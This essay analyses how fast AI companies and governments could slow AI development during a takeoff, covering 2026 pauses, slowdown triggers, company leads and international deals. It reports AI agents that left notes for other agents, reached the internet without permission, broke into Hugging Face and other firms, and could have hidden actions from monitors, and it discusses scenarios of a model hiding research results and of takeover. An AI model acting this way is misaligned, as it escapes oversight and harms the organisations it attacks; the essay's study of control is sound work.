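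In an accelerating takeoff, an early delay in slowing down allows less capability growth than its length suggests. In the example where each of ten doublings takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, only about three have happened after two thirds of the time. If that takeoff lasted three months, a company that took two months to react would still have seven doublings left. Without a slowdown, though, those seven would take only another month.

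A lag near the end allows far more progress than an equally long lag earlier on. Suppose a company wants to stop two doublings short of superintelligence, when its software is a quarter as efficient as superintelligence requires. The table shows how many doublings occur during a two-month lag, depending on when it starts. As before, the first doubling takes three months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gap | Doublings in the first two months | Doublings in the two months before the planned stop | Time from the planned stop to superintelligence |
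|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 0.7 | 4.2 | 9 days |
| 0.7, but never less than a month | 14 months | 0.7 | 2 | 2 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 78 months | 0.7 | 0.2 | 28 months |

In the first row, the company has to start reacting before AI has completed four of the ten doublings. If the company stops nine days late, it will already have superintelligence.

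An ending this sharp is unlikely, because many improvements take effect only in a newly trained model. In the second row, each doubling therefore takes at least one month, which gives the company two months to correct a mistake instead of nine days. Retraining also creates natural places to stop, since a company can decline to start its next training run. But if a single run brings several doublings, the company must decide whether to stop before the run begins, based on a forecast of what the new model will be able to do.

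### How quickly companies reacted in 2026

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. On 12 May an AI agent in a training run used an internal service for installing software to leave a note for other agents. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet without permission. One team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant it was.

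By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service by 8 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The agents regained internet access that day and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

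The decision to stop the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, close to the two-month lag in the example. It took almost all of that time to notice the problem. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

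The wider slowdown came later. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on 26 August. Its reasons were the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

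The second reason means the August slowdown was partly a response to a capability threshold. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and by 10 August it had said it was pausing parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns. A three-day lag is short even if the gap lasts only three months. But a company can test cyber skills fairly directly by giving a model systems to break into, whereas no comparable test exists for whether AI is about to speed up all of AI research.

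The second OpenAI case began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce the resumption until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks anyone who had planned around the pause would not have known from OpenAI that it was over.

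Anthropic found in a review of 141,000 past test runs that Claude had hacked three organisations, and disclosed this on 30 July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google was slower to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It did so in September, and only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This latest slowdown did not follow an incident. Amodei said the aim was to meet a higher standard of safety. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building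 a model, and runs from November to January. Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough by then.

| Case | Evidence or incident | Company notices | Slowdown begins | Announcement | Work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | First internet access 26 May, break-in 11 July | Alert 19 July, link to the attack 20 July | Tests stop from 19 July, wider pause later | Incident 21 July, wider pause 18 August | Some work by 18 August |
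| OpenAI, Astra's cyber skills | Preliminary test results | 7 August | By 10 August | By 10 August | Many Astra tasks still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September escape | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | Resumption announced 23 October | 1 October |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident | – | November | 30 November | January at the earliest |

These cases are good evidence that a company can stop quickly once it wants to, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would want to stop because of what its AI could do. A break-in happens on a particular date and has a victim, and the company can fix the flaw that allowed it. When research accelerates, there is no victim, experts can disagree about whether it has happened, and the company may regard it as a success. Each pause was also one company's decision about its own work, so these cases don't show how long several companies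 or governments would need to reach an agreement.

The OpenAI cases also show that stopping everything can waste part of a pause. After the July attack, OpenAI had to decide task by task what could safely restart, and on 18 August it was still moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems. In September it paused internal use of its leading models as well as their training. AI agents could still test its defences, but a company that switches off its best models loses much of the help that is supposed to make a late pause valuable. It could avoid some of this by preparing secure systems for safety work before the pause.

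### A twofold acceleration of research

A company could react sooner if it had agreed in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is the nearest existing example. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from additional compute or other inputs.

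A doubling of research speed could work well as a trigger because it may happen before the automated coder arrives. Part of the lag between the trigger and the slowdown would then fall before the gap, where it does little harm. But the doubling would be hard to recognise. Infobae gives METR's overall range for the acceleration at Anthropic as 1.3 to 3 times, so the threshold of 2 lies well inside it. Lorica reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

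Some of this uncertainty would shrink with time, but a short gap leaves little time for that. Suppose capability normally rises by 15 points a year on an index, and any one model can land 4 points above or below the trend by chance. If the pace doubles, new models pull ahead of the old trend by 1.25 points a month, so the difference takes more than three months to exceed what chance could produce. A tenfold acceleration would stand out in about 11 days, but by then the pace might already have doubled several times.

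The actual assessment took even longer than three months, counting from the date of the models in question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July may plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. METR began its work at Anthropic only on 12 August, so an evaluator permanently inside the company might have noticed sooner.

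People outside the company are at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up, published with its model Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times, lower than METR's 1.9 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's co-founder McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing in the statement reprinted by ETV Bharat that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. If he is right, publishing enough evidence to justify a slowdown could also speed up others, making a slowdown more necessary. Giving evaluators confidential access avoids part of this problem, but everyone else then has to trust the evaluators' judgment.

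### Coding uplift and task length

Coding uplift is closer to the start of the gap, because the gap starts with a coding milestone, the automated coder. Uplift is also hard to measure. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into them.

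The forecast depends heavily on which figure is used. Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 put the automated coder about 21 months away. A starting uplift of 12, with his other numbers unchanged, would put it about four months away. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the staff's figure covers all their work and not only coding. Still, a company that used such polls as a trigger could easily act more than a year too early or too late.

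Better surveys would help only partly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that earlier research had found people's answers to such questions poorly calibrated. A controlled trial, in which some people work with AI and some without, is more reliable but slow. METR suggests that evaluators could estimate how quickly automation is spreading by having an older model attempt the jobs that people now give to a newer one and counting its failures. This test needs no self-reports, and a company could repeat it with every new model.

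Counting code is quicker still, and Thomas Kwa of METR has used figures from Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's researchers. Not all of his colleagues accept his assumptions. One problem raised in discussion of his estimate is that when code is easy to produce, people can try more ideas without finding good ones any more often, so code output can rise sharply while research barely speeds up.

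Measured task length has a more basic weakness as a trigger. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, and perhaps no finite length does. Measurement also gets slower as AI improves, because someone usually has to spend three months on a task to find out that it takes a person three months. Evaluators can prepare such tasks in advance, but during a short gap they could not create new ones in time. Task length is therefore most useful for tracking progress before the gap, while tasks are still short enough to measure.

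No single measure is reliable enough to start a slowdown automatically. A company could combine them, for example by stopping if any two of the three passed a set level. That would catch more real accelerations than waiting for all three, and cause fewer false alarms than acting on any one. But the measures can share an error. All three would overstate progress if AI were much better at well-defined tasks than at the rest of research, and METR thinks its own index could have this problem.

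### A wait after every new model

Another approach is a rule that applies all the time. In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one. This rule takes effect without anyone having to notice an acceleration or make a new decision each time.

The waiting rule would have its greatest effect near the end of a fast takeoff. If every doubling in the ten-month example needed one new model and research stopped during each wait, the last doubling would take almost 18 days instead of under four, and the whole gap would grow from about 10 months to 14. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 20 to 30 months. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be smaller. The rule also would not slow progress that comes from people or additional chips.

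UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait. A company that lengthens it only after takeoff is under way will again need time to notice and decide, so the rule removes the lag only for the delay the company has already chosen.

### When a long gap offers no moment to act

With a five-year gap, a lag of two or even six months matters little. The danger is that no event ever prompts people to act. In METR's simpler forecasting model, AI takes over a growing share of research but never quite all of it, and no step looks very different from the one before. Research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − share automated), which is 2 at 50%, 5 at 80%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%.

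Slow acceleration is also easy to miss. If research speeds up by 15% every six months, its pace doubles in two and a half years, but each comparison with the previous six months shows an increase of only 15%, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it compares progress with a fixed period before AI contributed much.

Even a fixed baseline fails if progress does not keep accelerating. When each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, research gets slower throughout the gap, yet superintelligence still arrives after six and a half years. A trigger based on the pace of research might never go off, or might go off once at the beginning and then look like a false alarm. Developers would need a second trigger based on what AI can do, such as whether it can find and exploit serious security flaws without help.

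Postponing a slowdown is tempting in a long gap because each delay uses up so little of it. One month is less than 2% of a five-year gap, so a company can reasonably put off the decision until next month, when it will know more. If it repeats this reasoning every month for two years, 40% of the gap will be gone, even though no single postponement was obviously a mistake.

One remedy is to fix dates in advance for deciding whether to slow down. Anthropic has to decide in January whether to extend its current delay, even if nothing dramatic happens before then. A company that held such a review every six months would have about ten chances to slow down during a five-year gap. It could also require its directors to approve continuing, so that development stops if they cannot agree that it is safe.

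## Slowdowns by one company or country that is ahead

Even a company that acts in time can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up, unless it is willing to let them pass. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows such a slowdown month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has to decide how to use that lead.

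### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

In September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. The company's safety staff find circumstantial evidence that the model is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research results. The company shuts it down, goes back to an older model and builds a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in English.

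Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but people can see what it is planning. By January 2028, OpenBrain has used it to develop Safer-2, which has the right goals. In February, Safer-3 outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the other ending, where nobody slows down, OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027.

Changing to a safer design sets OpenBrain back about as much as a long pause would. Agent-4 makes AI research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. OpenBrain's earlier models reached 10 times in June and 25 times in August, so in October Safer-1 puts the company back roughly where it was at the start of August, a loss of more than two months, which is as long as its whole lead. A company that plans to use its lead for a pause should allow for this setback, because a safer AI may also be less capable.

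By December DeepCent has caught up, and OpenBrain gets ahead again only with the government's help. In November the President makes five trailing American companies give up their advanced AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. The ending therefore starts as Plan C, in which a company uses up its own lead, and turns into Plan B, in which a government hinders a rival.

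DeepCent never slows down. It suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't stop without falling behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that barely reduces performance. The method fails, so although OpenBrain's slowdown makes its own AI safe, the other leading AI is still misaligned.

Lifland told AXRP that the writers didn't give OpenBrain more time because of the assumptions about international politics that a longer slowdown would require. He agreed with the host that even the ending they wrote depends on humanity being luckier than it should expect.

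### Plan C and the pause at Min-H

In Greenblatt's original Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months, which it spends preparing a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. A handoff is the point at which people let AIs manage further AI development, including its safety. In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen expanded the plan in an alignment roadmap, which allows for a lead of one to twelve months. It was published with *AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the AI Futures Project. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

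The plan assumes a responsible company whose leaders would accept several months of delay but tend to favour going ahead. It also suits a country whose government will restrain its own companies but will neither sabotage China nor let it win. The company and the country may have very different leads. If the nearest American competitor is two months behind and the best Chinese company is seven months behind, the leading company can delay for two months by itself before a competitor catches up, while a government that holds back all the American companies can delay for seven.

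By default, the company keeps improving its AI until it reaches Min-H, the lowest general capability at which a handoff would be workable if the AI were also aligned. The company then stops raising the AI's general capability and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work before handing off.

Min-H describes only what an AI can do, so a Min-H AI may still be badly misaligned. A Min-H AI must be able to automate both AI research and technical safety research, so it comes later than the automated coder, though nobody knows how much later. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI would speed up AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times, and he is not confident in that range.

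Greenblatt and Larsen want to wait for Min-H partly because they expect later months to be more useful for safety work. Before Min-H, a handoff would fail however well-meaning the AI was. After it, they expect people to limit the pace of work, because a company could use a smarter AI's research only as fast as people could understand and check it. Once an AI can do all the relevant work and people have good reason to trust it, it should manage the rest of takeoff better than people could, because it works much faster.

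The argument depends on the period before Min-H being fairly safe. If AI could already escape or take over during that period, waiting would add a risk that the pause might not make up for.

The uncertainty about Min-H also makes it hard to say how much a pause would achieve. One estimate in the roadmap assumes that:

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)^0.6

If Min-H comes when AI research is 5 times as fast, safety research is about 2.6 times as fast, so a five-month pause allows as much safety research as 13 months without AI help. If AI research is 100 times as fast, the same pause allows 79 months' worth. The 79-month figure is probably too high, because the roadmap predicts that safety research will fall further behind as AI becomes more capable.

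The length of the pause depends on how much another month would improve safety and how much it would raise the risk of being overtaken. Signs that the AI is scheming favor a longer pause, and strong competitors favor a shorter one. The company should keep part of its lead for after the handoff, when the AIs will need time to build their successors safely.

### When to stop earlier or go further

A company might have to stop before Min-H because it can no longer control its AI. But Greenblatt and Larsen think a Plan C company should probably accept some risk of losing control on the way. If it used up its whole lead pausing at a weaker AI, it would have no time left to prepare the handoff when it reached Min-H. A company with an unusually large lead doesn't face this choice, because it can pause once before Min-H and again when it gets there.

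Going beyond Min-H makes sense if the company can control a smarter AI and that AI would really speed up safety work, although Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it would. It can also make sense if the company has a reliable way to prevent scheming in more capable models but has not finished preparing the handoff.

A company might also need a more capable AI because it isn't aiming for a handoff. For example, it could try to create digital copies of human brains, which could work at the speed of AI without people having to trust an AI's judgement. The roadmap estimates, very uncertainly, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, so a company with a lead of at most a year would have almost no chance of finishing in time.

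In practice, Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to go past Min-H too quickly and then hand off too late. Managers would want to stay in charge, but the AIs would work too fast for them to follow. Control would pass to the AIs without anyone deciding they were ready for it.

Even if a company follows the plan, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. The plan is a way to use a small amount of time well, and sometimes the company must go ahead despite substantial danger because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project rates a pause of this kind by the United States above a full race but still considers it a bad plan, because a few months is probably too short, the people who control an aligned superintelligence might abuse it, and the risk of a world war is too high.

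A company could also keep pausing after its lead runs out. It would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to its rivals, even as they overtook it. This would show governments that the company took the danger seriously enough to give up its position. But the rivals might not use its methods, and Greenblatt and Larsen think few chief executives would agree to such a pause.

### What six months are worth

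A lead measured in months can shrink while the difference in capability grows. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. OpenBrain's AI had made its algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast by early that year, so six months at that speed equal nine months of unaided research. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, but OpenBrain's speed-up has grown from 10 times to 25 during those two months, so that lead equals between 20 and 50 months of unaided research.

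The length of the gap has the same effect. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and nobody pauses. If the gap is also six months, the follower reaches the automated coder just as the leader reaches superintelligence. If the gap is 36 months, the follower is already five sixths of the way from the automated coder to superintelligence when the leader gets there.

The table shows how large that lead is if superintelligence is ten doublings of software efficiency away and each doubling takes the same amount of time. The leader pauses for five months and holds one month in reserve, while the follower continues at the same pace.

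| Gap | Leader's software advantage before the pause | Time the pause adds to the gap | Leader's software advantage after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 times | 83% | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 32 times | 42% | 1.8 times |
| 36 months | 3.2 times | 14% | 1.2 times |
| 60 months | 2 times | 8% | 1.1 times |

With a six-month gap, the leader can pause at Min-H for almost the whole length of its lead and still be clearly ahead. Its advantage after the pause is as large as it would have been before the pause with a 36-month gap. With a 36-month gap, the month of lead left after the pause gives it only a 20% advantage in software, which a rival with more chips might easily cancel out.

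The danger continues after the company hands off to its AIs. The AIs then have to stay ahead of less careful rivals, find a way to stop them, or give them safety methods that don't slow development much, since rivals in a race will probably refuse any that do. If the leader has to keep using safety methods that slow it down while its rivals go without, it can lose even after a successful pause.

Suppose the leader hands off with one month of lead left, and its safety measures make every further step take 25% longer. If superintelligence is three months away at full speed, the leader gets there in 3.75 months and the follower in four. If it is 18 months away, the leader takes 22.5 months and the follower 19, so the leader would need a lead of more than 4.5 months to get there first.

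But a slow takeoff also gives the leader time to rebuild its lead. If extra chips let it advance 20% faster than the follower, it gains one month every five months and recovers a five-month lead in 25 months. With a 36-month gap, it could therefore pause near the beginning, regain its lead and pause again before superintelligence, whereas in a six-month gap it would regain only about one month.

A slow takeoff also gives those with a small lead longer to gain more time than the lead alone provides. Greenblatt and Larsen want companies to use their AIs for this throughout the plan, for instance by demonstrating dangers to governments or developing ways to verify an agreement. If this work took a year to have any effect, it would come too late in a six-month gap, even if a pause added five months.

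### Whether the follower keeps its pace

The calculation so far assumes that the follower goes on at the same pace while the leader pauses. If the follower's pace changes, the leader can pause for:

longest pause = (lead − reserve) / follower's pace

The pace is relative to what it would have been without the pause, so 1 means the pace is unchanged. The next table again assumes a lead of six months and a reserve of one month.

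| Follower's pace during the pause | Longest pause | Time added to a 6-month gap | Time added to a 36-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 20 months | 333% | 56% |
| Half of normal | 10 months | 167% | 28% |
| Normal | 5 months | 83% | 14% |
| Twice normal | 2.5 months | 42% | 7% |

A follower that depends on the leader for its progress slows down when the leader stops, because it has nothing new to copy. It may have been copying published ideas, training its AI on the answers of the leader's AI, or stealing models. With a 36-month gap, a five-month pause adds so little that the follower's reaction can easily matter more than the gap.

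Greenblatt and Larsen call the strongest version of this "China match". It applies when American companies have poor security, the government can make all of them slow down, and China makes little progress except by stealing American models and algorithms. The American companies then move only as fast as China would have moved on its own.

For example, suppose American companies could get from the automated coder to superintelligence in 12 months. Chinese companies would need 36 months on their own, but they steal each new American model two months after it is built. If the Americans go at full speed, they have superintelligence in month 12 and China has it in month 14. If the Americans take two years longer, they are still about two months ahead at the end.

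With perfect security, the Americans could have had those two years anyway, since China would have been 24 months behind when they reached superintelligence. They could also have saved the time and used it at Min-H. If the Americans race to Min-H with poor security, China has a Min-H AI two months later, so the Americans have to take the extra time by going slowly from the start. They could still pause at Min-H, but only for as long as their small remaining lead allowed.

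The weakness of China match is that China could use stolen AI to do research. In *AI 2027*, stealing one of OpenBrain's early models would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. If stolen models cut China's time to superintelligence from 36 months to 18, matching China's pace would add six months to the American gap instead of 24. The Americans would also have to judge how fast China could go without their help, and they could easily underestimate it.

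Once a follower can no longer steal from the leader, it has to rely on its own chips. By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent has just lost its last spy and is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is at the level OpenBrain reached two months earlier. If it needs twice as long as OpenBrain to cover the same ground, it would take four months to reach OpenBrain's present level, which makes OpenBrain's lead four months on the definition used here. Counting the months since the leader was at the follower's current level can therefore understate the lead.

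A leader can also overestimate its lead, because a follower speeds up when it enters takeoff itself. In the takeoff where the first doubling takes three months and each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, a leader six months in has completed about 2.6 doublings. A follower that has just reached the automated coder would need six months to do the same, because its doublings get shorter too. If the leader assumed that the follower would keep taking three months per doubling, it would estimate its lead at 7.7 months. If it then paused for 6.7 months to keep one month in reserve, it would fall behind.

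The follower might also pause, which would make the leader's lead last much longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that leading labs should voluntarily pace their work and that such slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026).

Many people in the industry do not expect a leading company to slow down alone without outside help. Staff of AI companies who signed July's open letter wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone under "intense competitive pressure", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) say this is because less careful rivals would gain ground. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each slowed some of their work alone, but only for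 periods ranging from eleven days to a planned six weeks or more. A six-week pause uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, so it is weak evidence that a company would use up nearly all of its lead.

Competition may also be harder to resist when the leader is only just ahead. Lifland expects that in a closer race, the AI a company uses internally will differ less from the AI outsiders can see. Rivals would then have a more up-to-date model to copy, and the leader would have less time to use for a slowdown.

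### Plan D: no delay at all

In Plan D the company refuses to use its lead to slow down, so its small safety team gets no time beyond the gap between automated coding and superintelligence. The team tries to get useful safety research from the company's AI and to prepare a handoff that might plausibly be safe.

Suppose the team has a tenth of the company's research capacity. It can then do as much work over a six-month gap as the whole company could do in 18 days, and about three and a half months' worth over a 36-month gap. How much the team can do depends on its share of capacity as well as the length of the gap, and managers could increase that share without delaying any model.

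The team also can't count on being able to stop at Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen think it has so few people and chips of its own that it may have to wait for a more capable AI before it can finish even the basic preparations for a handoff. In a slow takeoff, it has time to wait. In the accelerating takeoff described above, the last five of the ten doublings take about six weeks in total, so a team that waited until halfway would have only those six weeks to use the better AI.

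A Plan D team therefore has a strong reason to prepare experiments, tests and secure systems before the gap begins. It can also try to change the company's plan. If the team can show managers convincing evidence of danger while the company still has a lead, they may decide to use that lead to slow down. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, and he stresses the influence of the people who work at or run AI companies.

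## Slowdowns by international agreement or government force

A company with a lead can slow down for months before its competitors catch up. A slowdown of years requires every serious competitor to slow down too, either because governments have agreed on it or because one government forces the others. Either takes time to arrange, and a short gap may end first.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives a year-by-year account of such an agreement, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation and does not expect events to follow it.

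### Plan A step by step

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop training new models, after a series of shocks from new AI systems. People can still use existing models, and most other countries join the agreement by 2030.

The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to check what the other's chips are doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how. The governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors can use sales records to trace many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of all chips, which then go to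 licensed data centres that the other side can audit.

The monitoring equipment for these data centres does not exist yet and would take one to two years to get ready, but it should be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the later cost at 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

In the scenario, training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. Companies have to publish how they train their models but keep the weights secret. The AI Futures Project wants most progress to come from additional chips, because governments can destroy chips if the deal fails, while a secret project can copy a better algorithm. Companies also have less reason to pay for research if they must publish what they discover. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario,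 has since conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI has reached the level of TED-AI, about as able as the best human experts, by 2035, and governments hold it there for about four years. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the rest live on a dividend paid out of the new wealth. Meanwhile, huge numbers of AIs work on alignment inside data centres built to prevent their escape, watched by AIs from other companies and countries. The project places the long pause at this level because it thinks this kind of control can work on TED-AI but would fail with a superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause continues.

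Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough. Tests may miss the worst failures if an AI hides its real aims, and developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain the AI with a different design. He thinks people working without AI help would probably need more than ten years, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need only a few years.

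Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, Rodriguez and Cox report. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the plan's chance of adoption soon after publication, so the range is only a rough guide. Semafor's *View* is more sceptical and compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed.

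### How early the deal has to exist

Without the deal, AI research in the scenario would have become fully automated in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed the same year. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* puts the default gap between TED-AI and superintelligence at only two months. Plan A is therefore a plan for a fast takeoff, and its deal comes about a year before research would have been automated.

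A slower takeoff would allow work on an international deal to start later. Suppose negotiators and engineers together need 18 months to get a verified deal into force, and governments want it in force by the middle of the gap.

| Gap | Deal must be in force | Work on it must start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months after the automated coder | 16.5 months before the automated coder |
| 12 months | 6 months after | 12 months before |
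| 36 months | 18 months after | When the automated coder arrives |
| 60 months | 30 months after | 12 months after the automated coder |

If the gap is three months, governments have to start working on a slowdown while companies still need their programmers, relying on forecasts that many politicians will not believe. A five-year gap lets them see AI replace those programmers, wait another year and still act in time.

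The scenario's 2029 deal may come too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the deal in his own scenario. The November forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The AI Futures Project says it chose 2029 because a scenario needs a definite timeline. It also says it wants something like Plan A soon because nobody knows how much time is left.

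Governments could shorten the preparations. In the first stage of the deal, inspectors only need to confirm that data centres are running old models and not training new ones, which should be easier than following everything researchers do. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop verification kits that existing data centres can install. The countries could then negotiate the rest of the deal during the training pause.

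Kokotajlo also now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research. In the scenario, about half of the world's AI compute goes to research in 2029, so such a rule would cut research compute by 60%. It would not require a treaty or foreign inspectors. Kokotajlo expects it to slow China as well, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. If he is wrong, the rule would shrink the United States' lead.

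The length of the gap also affects whether China would sign an agreement. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race, so a forced tie would benefit it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a deal could be good for China and still weaken the Communist Party leaders who would have to approve it. Another reader replied that those leaders could lose power or be killed if America got superintelligence first. That risk is greatest in a fast takeoff, because a country six months behind has no time to catch up. But a fast takeoff also gives American leaders more reason to refuse, since they would be giving up a race they expected to win.

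### Secret projects

Inspectors will miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. One reader, working from the branch of the scenario in which China tries this, estimated that the secret project would reach TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. He asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what companies would have done in one.

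The AI Futures Project answered that the secret project would have very few chips. In that branch, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the world had about 200 million at the start of 2029. Half of those were doing AI research, so the secret project has roughly a two-hundredth of that research compute. The group also expects inspectors to detect a project of this size, and to have better technology for doing so by 2040, including reliable lie detectors.

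If research runs about ten times slower on a two-hundredth of the compute, how long a pause can safely last depends on the gap. A secret project with that much compute that starts with an automated coder would need two and a half years to reach superintelligence if the gap at full speed is three months, ten years if it is 12 months, and 50 years if it is five years. During a ten-year pause, the project would reach superintelligence well before the end in the first case, but would still be decades away at the end in the last. These figures leave out the help the project would get from published research and the wear on its hidden chips, most of which a reader thought would fail after about five years of use.

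Theft could shorten the wait far more. If spies stole the weights of a TED-AI during the long pause, their project would have only the last step to superintelligence left, which takes two months at full speed in the scenario, or 20 months at a tenth of that speed. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends against publishing the weights of leading models, and wants data centres' outside connections to be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades.

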